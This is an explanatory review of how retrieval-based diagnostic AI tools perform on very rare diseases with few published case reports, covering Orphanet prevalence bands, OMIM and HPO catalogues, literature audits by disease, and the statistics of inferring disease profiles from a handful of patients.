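# Limits of retrieval-based medical AI for very rare diseases with little published literature

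## Rare diseases, their literature and the tools that search it

Under the European definition, a rare disease affects fewer than about 1 in 2,000 people. There are more than 6,500 recognised rare diseases, and for most of them, doctors' knowledge comes from published accounts of individual patients or families. Developers have begun to build diagnostic tools that search this literature and use a language model to write an answer from the results. Such a tool can find a forgotten paper that a doctor would never have come across. It cannot find what nobody has published, but its answer may look much the same whether or not the search found a relevant paper.

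### How rarity is classed

The United States draws its line at 200,000 people nationwide, which worked out at 86 per 100,000 when the Orphan Drug Act became law in 1983. The European Union's line is 50 per 100,000. Below those lines the usual scale is that of Orphanet, a European-funded network that catalogues rare diseases and sorts them by point prevalence, meaning the share of a population living with the disease at one moment. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, had usable Orphanet data for 3,585 diseases, and these fall very unevenly across the bands. (The lower three counts follow from the published totals and percentages.)

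| Orphanet band | Diseases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 in 10,000 | 149 | 4.2% |
| 1–9 in 100,000 | 241 | 6.7% |
| 1–9 in 1,000,000 | about 166 | 4.6% |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,029 | 84.5% |

The 149 diseases in the top row account for roughly four-fifths of the patients. A tool could therefore serve most rare-disease patients well while failing on nearly every rare disease, and an accuracy figure pooled over patients would not show those failures.

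"Ultra-rare" has no agreed cut-off. *Global insight into rare disease and orphan drug definitions*, a review of national rules, found a cut-off of 1 in 50,000 people in several places, while *The Value of Case Reports in Systematic Reviews from Rare Diseases* uses 1 in 100,000. Some studies reserve the term for diseases that affect fewer than one in a million. Here it means diseases that affect fewer than 1 in 100,000 people, shown in the bottom two rows of the table.

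Most diseases in the bottom row have no prevalence figure. For 2,840 of the 3,585 diseases, Orphanet had only a count of published cases (2,496 diseases) or families (344), and Nguengang Wakap and colleagues placed all of these in the rarest band by assumption. By subtraction, only about 190 diseases are in that band because of a prevalence estimate. A disease listed as affecting "fewer than one in a million" people therefore often has no measured prevalence. The proportion was almost the same in the July 2024 data, for which *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* (Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues, 2026) found that 79% of 3,728 diseases had only case or family counts.

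So a study that sorts diseases by Orphanet band is also, in part, sorting them by how people have written about them. Literature tier is a better way to sort diseases by how much a search tool has on each one, because it is a band set by the number of independent patients or papers in the tool's collection.

### Case reports as evidence

A case report describes in detail what doctors saw in one patient, how they reached a diagnosis and what treatments they tried. In genetics, case reports have often brought new syndromes to light, because a published description of an unusual combination of features lets a second doctor recognise it. *Medical case reports in the age of genomic medicine* notes that case reports have always favoured the curious and exceptional. That suits rare diseases, but it also creates bias, since an author may write up a patient because the patient was unusual.

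For common diseases, case reports rank far below randomised trials as evidence, but for a very rare disease they may be the best evidence available. Mucopolysaccharidosis type II, an inherited enzyme deficiency, affects about 1 person in 150,000, and even at that prevalence trials are very hard to run. Some diseases have a single reported case, according to *Assessing rare diseases prevalence using literature quantification*. *Agreement between results of meta-analyses from case reports and clinical studies* describes case reports as often the primary evidence that a new treatment works. A search tool for very rare diseases therefore relies on reports that are retrospective and have no blinding or comparison group.

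### Orphanet, OMIM and the HPO

Most tools do not work from the raw papers alone. They lean on three catalogues that people have distilled from them.

Orphanet's July 2025 release lists 6,527 disorders under 2,173 broader groups (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*). Each has a permanent code and a name, and nearly all have a short definition. To be listed, a disorder needs a clearly defined clinical picture and at least two unrelated patients in the literature, or two from one family if the genetic cause is clear. Since 2020 the curators have added an average of 123 disorders a year and retired 44. Another 325 are labelled "historic" because no one has published on them for 25 years.

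OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man), which covers human genes and genetic conditions, began in 1966 as a printed catalogue of 1,486 entries. *Phenotyping patients to characterize disorders and establish disease genes* (Hamosh, 2026), written by OMIM's director, reports 28,147 entries, with about 250 new "phenotypes" a year. OMIM uses "phenotype" to mean a whole disorder or trait, while elsewhere in this field it means a single observable feature of a patient, such as seizures or short stature. When OMIM's staff build an entry for a new disorder, they take the features present in more than half of the described patients and check whether the combination resembles something already known. OMIM and Orphanet overlap only in part, with 63% of Orphanet's disorders mapping to an OMIM number.

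The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) is the standard vocabulary for features. *Using GPT-4 to annotate the severity of all phenotypic abnormalities* reports that it has more than 17,500 terms. The project also publishes disease profiles that use this vocabulary. A profile can record how often a feature occurs, when it begins, and which features never occur. In an example from the HPO documentation, a displaced lens is frequent in Marfan syndrome but not characteristic of Loeys-Dietz syndrome 1, so its absence helps to tell these two connective tissue disorders apart. Frequencies can appear as raw counts, such as 9 out of 12 patients.

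The catalogues draw on one another. Until about 2018, the HPO project extracted profiles automatically from OMIM's summaries. Its curators now read the papers themselves, but they still rely on OMIM to confirm and name a new disease. Information about a newly found disorder therefore passes from the patient to a paper, an OMIM entry, an HPO profile and finally the release that a tool's builders download, and it can stall at any of these steps.

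### From query to answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds documents and a language model writes its answer from them. *Decoding Rarity* (Carbonari, Veltri and Guzzi, 2024), a survey of language models in rare disease, describes RAG as supplying outside medical knowledge when the model is queried.

A retrieval system searches an index, a fixed collection of documents or disease profiles built before any question arrives. Pérez-García, García-Criado and colleagues (2026), in *A text mining and ontology-based approach using phenotypes to obtain relevant literature*, built one from PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. Their software splits abstracts and full articles into paragraphs and sentences, leaving out tables, figure captions, reference lists and collections of conference abstracts. Omitting tables matters for rare diseases because an index can then include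 a paper but lack its details about individual patients. Hamosh wants every paper on a new disease gene to include detailed features for each affected person, and OMIM's writers work from large supplementary tables of such features.

The user then enters a query, either as free text or as a list of HPO terms. A keyword search, usually BM25, scores each passage by the query words it contains, giving more weight to words that appear in few documents. An embedding search converts the query and each passage into long lists of numbers, arranged so that similar meanings lie close together, so a search for "small head" can find "microcephaly". A second, slower model may then process each promising passage together with the query and reorder the results, which roughly doubles the computing time in the Pérez-García software. That software also tags every document with the HPO terms that its sentences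 resemble, then compares the tagged document with the patient's list.

The system keeps the best few passages, the "top k", and discards the rest. The Pérez-García tool stops there and shows the doctor a ranked list of papers. A RAG system passes the k passages to a language model, which writes the answer.

A search for the five nearest passages ranks them only relative to the other passages available, so it returns five however far they are from the query, unless someone has set a minimum score. Without a minimum, it returns five passages even when nothing has been published on the disease.

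*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, a system built on language models of that period that runs these steps in a loop. It accepts free text, HPO terms or a file of genetic variants. A central model sends specialised programs to search papers, guidelines and earlier cases, drafts candidate diagnoses, and searches again to confirm or refute them. If it rules out every candidate, it repeats the process. The output is a ranked list of diseases, each with a chain of reasoning linked to its sources.

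### Answering from memory and ranking by profile

A language model can also answer without searching, using its parametric knowledge, which is what it retains from training. Zhao and colleagues compared DeepRare with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models from 2024 and 2025 running without search, and DeepRare scored higher. For someone judging a tool, being able to inspect what it draws on matters as much as the score. Anyone with access to an index can check whether it contains a given disease, but there is no way to list a model's parametric knowledge. A RAG answer can draw on both sources, because the model that writes it may fall back on parametric knowledge when the retrieved passages are unhelpful.

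Phenotype rankers, such as the well-known Exomiser and LIRICAL, are an older and simpler kind of program. They compare the patient's HPO terms with every curated profile and rank the diseases or genes by fit. They cannot invent a disease because they do not generate prose. If the patient's disease has no profile, however, they cannot identify it and will still rank another entry first.

Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) examine that last property in *One Score, Two Decisions*. They separate two questions that developers commonly settle with the top candidate's score: whether that candidate is right, and whether any right candidate is on the list. The gap between the two highest scores was a good guide to whether the top candidate was right, but a poor guide to whether the list contained a right answer. Subtracting one score from the other cancels whatever all the candidates have in common,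 including how well the patient fits the list as a whole. The correct diagnosis was always among the candidates in their rare-disease benchmark, so they had to test the second question on other material, by deleting the right answers from a collection of scientific abstracts and from medical vocabularies.

Three measures of how such systems perform are Recall@1, answer rate and selective accuracy. If a tool ranks the correct disease first for 200 of 1,000 patients, its Recall@1 is 20%. If it answers only the 100 cases with the highest confidence scores and defers the rest, its answer rate is 10%, and if 60 of those answers are right, its selective accuracy is 60%. Many papers call the answer rate "coverage", which is easy to confuse with index coverage, the share of diseases for which the index holds usable evidence. A tool can have a high answer rate and low index coverage, or the reverse.

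### Five ways a case can fall outside the system

A query is out of scope if the index holds no adequate evidence for it or if the builders did not design the system to answer it. A case is out of distribution if it is unlike those used to train or test the system, though the index may still hold plenty on the disease. The two can overlap. Graceful degradation, which is desirable in both situations, means that as evidence runs out, the system gives a broader or more hedged answer, or withholds it, instead of staying specific and confident.

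An invented patient, a four-year-old girl, has seizures, short stature, a small head and hearing loss. Her doctor enters these features into a retrieval-based diagnostic tool. In what follows, her features stay the same and only the facts behind her case change.

Suppose first that her disease is in the literature but missing from the index. Two papers describe it, and OMIM created its entry a month after the tool's last update. The doctor sees five other diseases, each sharing two or three of her features and each with genuine, accurate citations, but not the disease she has. A newer index would solve the problem. With the old one, a good reply would give the date of the index, say that the match is weak, and perhaps name one of Orphanet's broader groups instead of a specific disease.

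The index may instead contain the patient's disease, but only from one report about two brothers. The tool lists the correct name fourth, with "hearing loss: 100%" beside it, because both brothers had hearing loss. Hamosh asks authors to print the numerator and denominator, and to give a percentage only when they have data on most of the patients. A tool's display could follow the same rule, and "two patients, one family" would be more informative to the doctor than the percentage.

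The problem is harder when her disease is well documented but she does not resemble the published patients, which is the out-of-distribution case in the strict sense. They were teenagers who had lost their sight, while she is four and sees normally. The tool ranks a different disease first, with good citations and a high score, and leaves the true one off the list. Hamosh considers it normal for the known features of a disease to broaden as more patients are found, and estimates that 30% of disease genes cause more than one recognisable condition. One of her examples is the gene FLVCR1. Variants in it cause a disease of the retina and nerves, but in 2024 a study of 30 patients from 23 families also linked it to profound developmental delay, a small head, epilepsy and early death. A safeguard that counts papers would let the tool's wrong answer through because enough papers exist.

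Suppose the diagnosis is now settled and correct, and the doctor asks the same tool which seizure drug to use and whether the girl will reach adulthood. Its index consists of feature profiles and descriptive reports, with almost nothing on how patients responded to each drug. The tool returns a fluent paragraph recommending a drug, with citations to trials in a more common form of epilepsy. Doctors also borrow evidence from other diseases, though they know they are doing it. *Generating evidence for diagnosis and therapy of RarE LIVEr disease* notes that treatment for many rare conditions follows guidelines for supposedly similar, more common ones, often without evidence that the conditions are similar. A better answer from the tool would say that its evidence comes from another disease, or decline the question and say that it needs a different tool.

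Finally, perhaps nobody has ever described the girl's disease. The screen would look the same as in the missing-entry case, with five neighbours and real citations, but updating the index would not help because there is no paper to add. Curators also have to judge whether a patient has a new disease or an atypical form of a known one. Under Hamosh's test, a new disorder must differ in its features, course or age of onset, and not just in severity, or else in its pattern of inheritance or kind of mutation. A system could legitimately answer with Orphanet's code for patients who remain undiagnosed after full investigation. If sequencing has found a suspicious gene, the system could also refer the doctor to GeneMatcher, a service that connects doctors and researchers interested in the same gene. By April 2026, GeneMatcher had found matches for 12,595 of its 16,976 submitted genes, and papers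 citing it have reported more than 830 new disease genes.

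## Counting what has been published on each disease

The builders of a diagnostic tool can check whether its index includes published reports of two hundred patients with a given disease, two, or none. They should do this for each disease in the test before measuring accuracy, because the score is hard to interpret without these counts.

The audit produces a table with one row per disease, including the date of the search. The auditor chooses a list of diseases, collects their current and past names, searches the index for those names, removes duplicate and irrelevant papers, counts the patients in the remaining papers, and sorts the diseases into literature tiers. Most of the work is in collecting names and counting patients, and several of the published counts cover papers but not patients.

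### Choosing the list

The choice of which list of diseases to use can greatly change the count. *Annotating and indexing scientific articles with rare diseases* reports more than 2.4 million articles on rare diseases between 2012 and 2022, but the disease with the most articles was acute respiratory coronavirus infection, followed by tuberculosis. Such a total doesn't indicate how much has been published on a syndrome with three known families.

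Orphanet's list is a better start, though it mixes three levels of classification. In *Unveiling the depth of the knowledge gap*, Ardigò, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) began with the list's 11,690 entries from December 2022, made up of 2,488 groups of disorders, 7,952 disorders and 1,250 subtypes. A paper about a group may not describe any particular disorder in it, and an auditor who adds up all three levels will count some papers two or three times. The disorder is usually the right unit, with extra rows for subtypes that doctors diagnose or treat differently, and finer rows still for tumours.

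The same mixture of levels affects counts of how many diseases have a curated profile. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* (Groza, Marcello and colleagues, 2025) used Orphanet annotations from December 2024 and the HPO project's annotation file from March 2025. It found phenotype annotations for 4,281 of 10,892 Orphanet entries (39%) and for 8,363 of 8,669 OMIM entries in the HPO file (96%). The profiles in the two resources are about equally detailed, with a median of 15 features per disease in Orphanet and 13 in the HPO file.

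Much of the gap comes from what each total includes. The Orphanet total presumably includes groups and subtypes, since the July 2025 release has only 6,527 disorders, and a group has little need for its own profile. If all 4,281 annotated entries were disorders, about two-thirds of disorders would have a profile. The OMIM total comes from the annotation file itself, so it leaves out most diseases that the HPO curators have not reached. The two catalogues also differ in scope, because Orphanet, unlike OMIM, lists infections, immune diseases and cancers. So 39% is probably too low an estimate of index coverage, and 96% is probably too high. Since 6,715 Orphanet entries have an OMIM cross-reference, a tool can fill some of Orphanet's gaps from OMIM, but only where both entries describe the same disease.

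### Finding every name

Searching only for a disease's listed name will miss papers that use another name. In *Synonym Augmentation for Rare Disease Identification in Unstructured Data*, Valinejad, Moon and colleagues (2026) searched US research grants for the 12,004 entries in a government list of rare diseases. They added synonyms, dropped terms of fewer than five characters because they were likely to be abbreviations, and added versions with each word cut to its root, which produced 60,640 search terms. Exact matching still linked a project on "hurler/scheie syndrome" to Scheie syndrome, when the better match was Hurler-Scheie syndrome, which has its own entry. They therefore preferred the longer name unless the shorter one occurred more often.

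Ambiguous abbreviations can greatly inflate counts of papers on a disease. In *Assessing rare diseases prevalence using literature quantification*, Shourick, Wack and Jannot found that one search design returned more than 100,000 papers for each of nine diseases. They attributed eight of the nine results to OMIM abbreviations such as "FACE" for Fanconi anaemia and "SD" for free sialic acid storage disease. Abbreviations in hospital notes cause similar errors. In *RDMA*, Wu, Cross and Sun (2025) re-examined a public set of rare-disease labels in which "MR", usually magnetic resonance, had been labelled as multicentric reticulohistiocytosis, and "NPH", a type of insulin, as normal pressure hydrocephalus. After a clinician removed wrong terms and added missing ones, the number of labels fell from 1,073 to 333.

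Links between vocabularies can also be too broad or missing. The ninth disease in the Shourick study was obesity due to pro-opiomelanocortin deficiency, a rare genetic disorder. Its Orphanet entry led to the OMIM term "Obesity", and from there to PubMed's general subject heading for obesity. Without the OMIM and PubMed terms, the search returned 30 papers. More often, there is no link. Only 1,753 of Orphanet's 9,408 entries at the time had an equivalent among PubMed's subject headings.

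Hospitals mostly record diagnoses using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and Wu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that more than half of Orphanet's codes have no direct ICD equivalent. If a developer takes the list of diseases from hospital records, diseases without an equivalent may be left out of the literature search, or grouped under a broader code with so many papers that it is hard to see how little has been published on each one.

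Counts are harder to correct when a disease has been renamed or split. Catalogues now divide developmental and epileptic encephalopathy into numbered forms, many tied to a gene. An older paper may use only the broad name, and without a genetic result nobody can tell whether its patient had form 4 or form 11. The auditor can count such a paper toward the group but not toward a specific form.

### How many papers a disease has

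Shourick, Wack and Jannot ran three PubMed searches on the same 3,128 diseases, of which 2,970 were in Orphanet's rarest band. The counts depended heavily on the search terms.

| Search terms | Diseases with no papers | Median papers in the rarest band |
|---|---|---|
| Orphanet names and synonyms | 1,761 (56%) | 0 |
| The same, plus PubMed subject terms | 1,423 (45%) | 1 |
| Orphanet, PubMed and OMIM terms, including abbreviations, in more fields | 1,063 (34%) | 4 |

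Orphanet lists a disorder only if published papers have described patients with it, so a count of zero often means that the search missed an existing paper. The third search finds more of these papers, but it also returned 100,000 results for Fanconi anaemia. An auditor cannot get a reliable count from any one of these searches without reading some of the results.

The 2026 count by Ardigò and colleagues is much higher. They left out cancers and used software that drew on five medical vocabularies. Only 207 of 5,257 diseases (4%) had no publications, trials or drug approvals, usually because of an unclear classification, a historical entry or a very recent discovery. Another 2,634 diseases, half the total, had publications but no registered trial, European orphan drug designation or approved drug. These had a median of 54 papers, and a quarter of them, about 660, had seven or fewer. The 1,914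 diseases that had reached a trial but no further had a median of about 1,220 papers.

These two studies cannot both be right about how many rare diseases have no papers. Shourick's sample was almost entirely from the rarest band, but that cannot fully explain a drop from 45% to 4%. Better synonym matching and false matches probably each explain part of it. Ardigò and colleagues put the possible error of their software at 10–15%, and they checked only the 207 empty entries by hand. One disease in their publications-only group had 19,816 papers, which suggests a naming error rather than a neglected disease. The lower end of their distribution is more believable than Shourick's zeros, but their figure of 54 is best read as the number of papers that mention a disease, many of which will not describe a patient.

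Shourick and colleagues also showed that the number of papers on a disease predicts its prevalence well. That result is partly circular, because Orphanet often bases its prevalence bands on counts of published cases. They list research funding, patient associations, severity and commercial interest as other influences on the number of papers. Rare genetic forms of obesity, for example, attract researchers who hope to treat the common form.

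### From papers to patients

A search for papers on a disease can return some that mention it only in passing or not at all. *RareLens* (2026) describes a diagnostic system whose builders searched PubMed for case reports on each Orphanet disease and kept up to 100 articles for each. The search could match the separate words of a name in any field, so a report with "down" in one sentence and "syndrome" in another would count towards Down syndrome. The limit of 100 doesn't affect a disease with three genuine reports, but loose matches could easily outnumber those reports.

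Valinejad and colleagues dealt with passing mentions by scoring each disease name according to where it appeared. A name got 20 points in the title, seven in a sentence about the project's aim, and one in an ordinary present-tense sentence. They ignored negated sentences and those in the past tense, which in a grant application usually describe earlier work. On a scale from 0 to 1, projects that reviewers had judged relevant averaged 0.83 and irrelevant ones 0.56. Similar scores could rank papers for a human reader, but the past-tense rule would not work for case reports, which are written almost entirely in the past tense.

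Papers that do describe patients vary in how many they include. The dataset *ZebraMap* has 69,146 cases from 36,131 articles on 1,727 diseases, or nearly two cases per article, so a count of papers can underestimate the number of published cases as well as overestimate it. Groza and colleagues used a curated collection of 8,174 patients with 516 diseases. The mean was about 16 patients per disease, but the median was five, and one disease had 462.

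This invented example shows how much the two counts can differ. A search for a genetic syndrome returns 12 papers, and the auditor reads them all.

| Papers | Content | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First report, on two brothers | 2 |
| 2–4 | The same brothers: eye findings, the causative gene, a ten-year follow-up | 0 |
| 5 | An unrelated girl | 1 |
| 6 | A laboratory study of the girl's cells | 0 |
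| 7 | A sequencing study of 300 children, one of whom has the syndrome | 1 |
| 8 | A conference abstract of the sequencing study | 0 |
| 9–10 | Reviews that list the syndrome in a table | 0 |
| 11 | A mouse study | 0 |
| 12 | A different disease with the same abbreviation | 0 |

The 12 papers are based on four patients in three families. Software that removes duplicates would probably drop only the conference abstract, because the four papers on the brothers have different titles and findings. The auditor has to compare the mutation, country, ages and authors to recognise that these papers describe the same brothers. The table should record families as well as patients, because brothers share many genes besides the faulty one, so a feature they have in common may not come from the disease.

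The tool's index may hold even less than has been published. If it contains only abstracts, it omits the child in the sequencing study, whose details are in a supplementary table, and leaves three patients in two families. A paywall can have the same effect if it limits the builders to a paper's abstract. A report in Japanese or Polish may be absent, or indexed under a name that an English search does not match. The literature tier should reflect what the index holds, with the published total in a separate column so that the builders can see which gaps they could fill by adding papers.

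Licences and selection rules can remove far more than that. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a study of rare skin diseases, checked the licences of 90,849 case reports from 45 dermatology journals and ended with 5,674 articles. These describe 6,354 cases of 2,101 conditions, 1,277 of which have a single case. The most frequent diagnosis was basal cell carcinoma, a very common cancer, with 86 cases. A low count in a collection like this therefore does not show that a disease is rare or that little has been written about it. *MMRareBench* (Ning, 2026) reduced 14,700 case reports to 1,756 test items on 403 diseases. One of its filters kept only reports on single patients, which would exclude the first paper in the invented example.

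### CliniqIR's cut-off of 100 abstracts

*Retrieval-Based Diagnostic Decision Support* (Abdullahi, Mercurio and colleagues, 2024) describes CliniqIR, a system that searches 33 million PubMed abstracts and uses no generative language model. CliniqIR retrieves the 100 abstracts closest to a patient's notes and counts how many of them mention each condition. To account for thin literature, it multiplies each count by a weight that is higher for conditions that few abstracts mention. The condition with the highest product is the leading diagnosis.

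This method puts a disease with few abstracts at a disadvantage. If only three abstracts mention it, its count cannot exceed three, however well they fit the patient. The weight partly compensates for this. It is usually the logarithm of the total number of abstracts divided by the number that mention the disease, which gives about 16.2 for a disease with three abstracts and 7.0 for one with 30,000. If all three of its abstracts are retrieved, the rare disease scores 48.6. The common disease scores higher, at 49.0, if it appears in only seven of the 100 retrieved abstracts.

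Abdullahi and colleagues found that CliniqIR did better on diagnoses with more abstracts, and they restricted their main results to those with at least 100, which they acknowledge as a limitation. This cut-off would exclude most of the rarest diseases. In Shourick's best-performing search, the count that best separated the rarest band from the other diseases was about 104 papers, and roughly nine in ten diseases in that band fell below it. The two studies counted differently, so the match is only approximate. Even on the more generous count by Ardigò and colleagues, well over half of the publications-only diseases would miss the cut-off. CliniqIR's main scores are therefore very little evidence of how it performs on the diseases for which a literature search is most likely to find too little.

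The cut-off also removes conditions that are not rare. The main test used intensive-care records with 2,634 diagnoses coded in ICD-9, an older version of the ICD, and many of the codes matched no abstracts. Abdullahi and colleagues give "closed fracture of the sternum" as an example of a condition that may get little attention in PubMed. Surgeons do write about this injury, but they probably don't use the billing code's wording. The researchers plan to link such codes to their broader parent codes. Developers who adopt a similar cut-off should separate diagnoses with no literature from those the literature describes in other words, and report how many of each the cut-off removed.

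### Drawing the tiers

Tier boundaries are a matter of judgement, but some are clearly unhelpful for a search tool. Ardigò and colleagues put every disease with fewer than 1,000 publications in their lowest band, which holds 72% of the diseases. That suits a study of drug development, but in a search tool it would put a disease with one patient in the same tier as a disease with several hundred papers.

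In *Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset*, Islam, Jamal and Alkhathlan (2026) sorted diseases by the number of cases available for training, into bands including 1–4, 10–49 and 50 or more. An index could use bands of 0, 1–4, 5–9, 10–49 and 50 or more independent patients. The lower bands are narrower because a fifth patient adds much more to what is known about a disease than a fifty-fifth. Dividing diseases at five patients would split the curated collection that Groza and colleagues used roughly in half. The invented syndrome belongs in the 1–4 band, although a count of papers would have put it in 10–49.

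Diseases with no patients in the index need their own tier, because a tool should respond differently when it has no evidence to draw on. An auditor with limited time should check this tier by hand first, since many of these diseases appear to have no patients only because of naming problems.

The number of test cases limits how finely the builders can divide the diseases into tiers. If a tool gets half of 20 cases right in one tier, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points. With 200 cases it is about seven. A small difference between two adjacent tiers with 20 cases each could easily be due to chance, so it may be better to merge them. The builders should set the tier boundaries before they see any scores, because afterward they may be tempted to choose the ones that make the results look best. They should also repeat the search with a second set of terms and record how many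 diseases change tier.

Disease catalogues keep changing, so a disorder's tier can change even when the literature does not. For example, if Orphanet splits a disorder with eight patients into two, both may fall into the 1–4 tier. Each audit therefore needs to record the release date of the disease list as well as the date of the index.

The table should also keep the identifier of every paper it counts. For OMIM diseases, the HPO annotation file already lists the publications behind each profile. Jiang and colleagues warn that test results can look too good when a test patient and the disease profile come from the same publication. To avoid a related problem, Islam and colleagues kept all cases from one article on the same side of the split between training and test data. That would not be enough for the two brothers, whose four papers could fall on both sides. The risk is greatest in the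 lowest tiers. If a disease has only one published report and the test patient comes from it, the tool is matching the patient with his own case report. For a fair test, the builders would have to remove that report from the index, and the disease would then belong in the tier with no patients.

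## What a few case reports can and cannot establish

One carefully described patient can show that a combination of features occurs, but it takes many more patients to show how often each feature occurs, which features the disease rarely causes, and whether the suspected gene is responsible. A diagnostic tool needs some of this information for every disease it ranks, and for a disease in the 1–4 tier, that information has to come from one to four patients. A misread sentence or an atypical patient can then distort the disease's whole profile.

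### From a paper to a disease profile

Software that builds profiles from papers has to find the names of diseases and features, work out which features belong to which disease, translate them into standard terms and count the patients. *An Automatic and End-to-End System for Rare Disease Knowledge Graph Construction* (Cao, Sun and Cross, 2024) describes AutoRD, a system that does much of this with GPT-4. It matches the text against a dictionary of medical terms and uses a list of negation words to catch phrases such as "no seizures". GPT-4 then adds terms that the dictionary missed, including stand-ins such as "this disease", and sorts all the terms by type. AutoRD also looks for relations between the terms, such as a disease producing a certain sign.

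Cao and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of true items the software found. AutoRD scored 83.5% for the names of rare diseases, 56.1% across all types of term and only 38.6% for relations. The relations score matters most here because a disease profile is a list of relations. GPT-4 is now an old model and current ones probably do better, but the test was also fairly easy. Its passages came from general descriptions of diseases by the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), a US patient organisation. A case report also mentions diagnoses that the doctors ruled out, illnesses in relatives and side effects of treatment, and software can mistake any of these for a feature of the disease.

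*Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition* (Xi, Deng and Wang, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the same collection. Most of GPT-4o's errors were about where a term begins or ends. These can be harmless, but an extractor that shortens "sudden hearing loss in one ear" to "hearing loss" has recorded a different feature. Giving GPT-4o reference text from a search brought little overall gain, though it helped the model find more signs and symptoms. The experts who labelled the collection did not fully agree with one another, and their agreement averaged an F1 of 83.5%.

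Translating phrases into standard terms seems more dependable. Groza and colleagues accepted a match between a phrase and an HPO term only if three small language models all agreed on it. When they checked the results for 500 diseases by hand, 2.5% of the matches were wrong. They checked only whether the term matched the phrase, not whether the disease causes the feature.

A lot of these errors do little damage when many papers describe a disease. Suppose software has a 90% chance of success at each of three tasks: finding the disease, finding the feature and connecting the two. It will record a feature from a single paper about 73% of the time. If three papers mention the feature and the errors are independent, the chance of missing it in all three is about 2%.

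Case reports also leave out many normal findings, which makes it hard to estimate how common a symptom is. If reports describe three children, one with hearing loss, the software may record a frequency of 1 in 3. But if only that child had a hearing test, the correct figure is 1 in 1. With 40 patients, a curator could leave out the untested ones and still have a usable sample.

### How much three patients can show

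If all three published patients with a disease have seizures, the data are still compatible with fewer than a third of all patients having them. The exact 95% confidence interval starts at about 29%, the frequency *p* at which three out of three would have a 2.5% chance of occurring (*p*³ = 0.025).

A few case reports also cannot rule out a feature that none of them mentions. If one patient in five has a feature, the chance that five published patients all lack it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. It takes 14 patients to bring that chance below 5%.

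| Published patients | Lower 95% bound if all have a feature | Chance that none has a one-in-five feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 29% | 51% |
| 5 | 48% | 33% |
| 10 | 69% | 11% |
| 30 | 88% | 0.1% |

These figures assume that the patients are unrelated. The invented syndrome in the literature audit had four patients in three families. If all four had hearing loss, the lower bound on its frequency would be 40% counting patients and 29% counting families, and the family figure is safer.

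This uncertainty matters more when a feature is absent than when it is present. LIRICAL weighs features by likelihood ratios, which compare how often a feature occurs in the candidate disease with how often it occurs otherwise. Suppose a feature occurs in 1% of patients with other diseases. Finding it multiplies the odds of the candidate disease by 100 if every patient with that disease has it, and by 29 if only 29% do. Not finding it would rule out the disease in the first case but lower the odds by only about a quarter in the second. So with three patients, a tool can reasonably count a distinctive feature as evidence when it is present, but should give little weight to its absence. A simple correction is to add one imaginary patient with the feature and one without, which turns three out of three into 80% and 30 out of 30 into 97%.

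A feature that is common in the general population may also appear in case reports by coincidence. If one child in five is short-sighted, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of three children with the disease will be short-sighted, even if the disease has no effect on the eyes.

### Why more papers may not correct an error

If several papers report on the same question, software can take a majority vote. Suppose it misreads 10% of papers, and the errors are independent. With three papers, the vote is wrong only if at least two are misread, which happens 2.8% of the time. With five papers, the figure is 0.9%. With two papers, the readings differ 18% of the time and a vote cannot settle which is right, but the software can flag the conflict for a curator.

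In practice, the errors are often related. A program that misreads an abbreviation in one paper will tend to misread it in others. Later authors may copy a description from the first report, and several papers may describe the same patients, like the four papers on the two brothers in the audit. If the doctors in the first report made the wrong diagnosis, every follow-up of that family will repeat it.

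Combining papers loses most of its benefit if their errors are even partly dependent. Suppose each paper has a 10% error rate, but half of those errors come from a shared cause that makes all the papers wrong together. A majority vote among five papers is then wrong about 5.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% if the errors were independent, and adding more papers cannot bring the rate below 5%.

### Who gets written up

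Case reports are biased toward unusual patients, and software cannot correct for this by reading them more carefully. Suppose 20% of people with a disease have a severe form, and doctors are five times as likely to publish a severe case as a mild one. About 56% of published patients will then have the severe form. A hundred such reports would give a narrower confidence interval than five, but it would still be centred on about 56% instead of 20%. A tool trained or tested on these reports may therefore miss mild cases and give families too bleak a prognosis.

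Early descriptions also change as doctors learn whom to test. Doctors look for a disease in people who resemble the first patients, so they find milder or different cases only when laboratories sequence the gene in more people. The revised description of FLVCR1 disease is one example. An index may hold both the old and new descriptions with no sign that the new one revises the old.

Experts may also redraw the boundaries of the disease. Wright, Thaxton and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Clinical-Grade Gene–Disease Validity Classifications Through the ClinGen Data Platforms*, give the example of the gene *LMNA*, for which OMIM listed 11 separate conditions in September 2023. Experts have to decide which of these belong to one spectrum and which are distinct. Their decision changes symptom frequencies, even without new case reports. If four patients with one condition all have hearing loss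 and six patients with another have normal hearing, merging the two produces a disease with hearing loss in 40% of patients.

### Gene–disease claims that experts now dispute

For many genetic diseases, a doctor first wants to know whether a variant in a particular gene could be the cause. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen) began grading the evidence for such claims in 2013. Wright and colleagues write that this was necessary because catalogues recorded published claims without grading them, many claims rested on few papers, and the literature is biased toward novelty.

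ClinGen's curators score a gene-disease claim by giving points for genetic evidence from patients and for laboratory experiments. According to *Systematic gene-disease relationship (GDR) curation unveils 61 gene-disease associations*, 1–6 points make a claim "limited", 7–11 "moderate" and 12–18 "strong" or "definitive". A definitive claim must also have held up over time, usually in at least two independent studies over three years, so a newly described disease cannot normally reach that grade however convincing its first paper is. If the evidence conflicts, experts can class the claim as "disputed" or "refuted".

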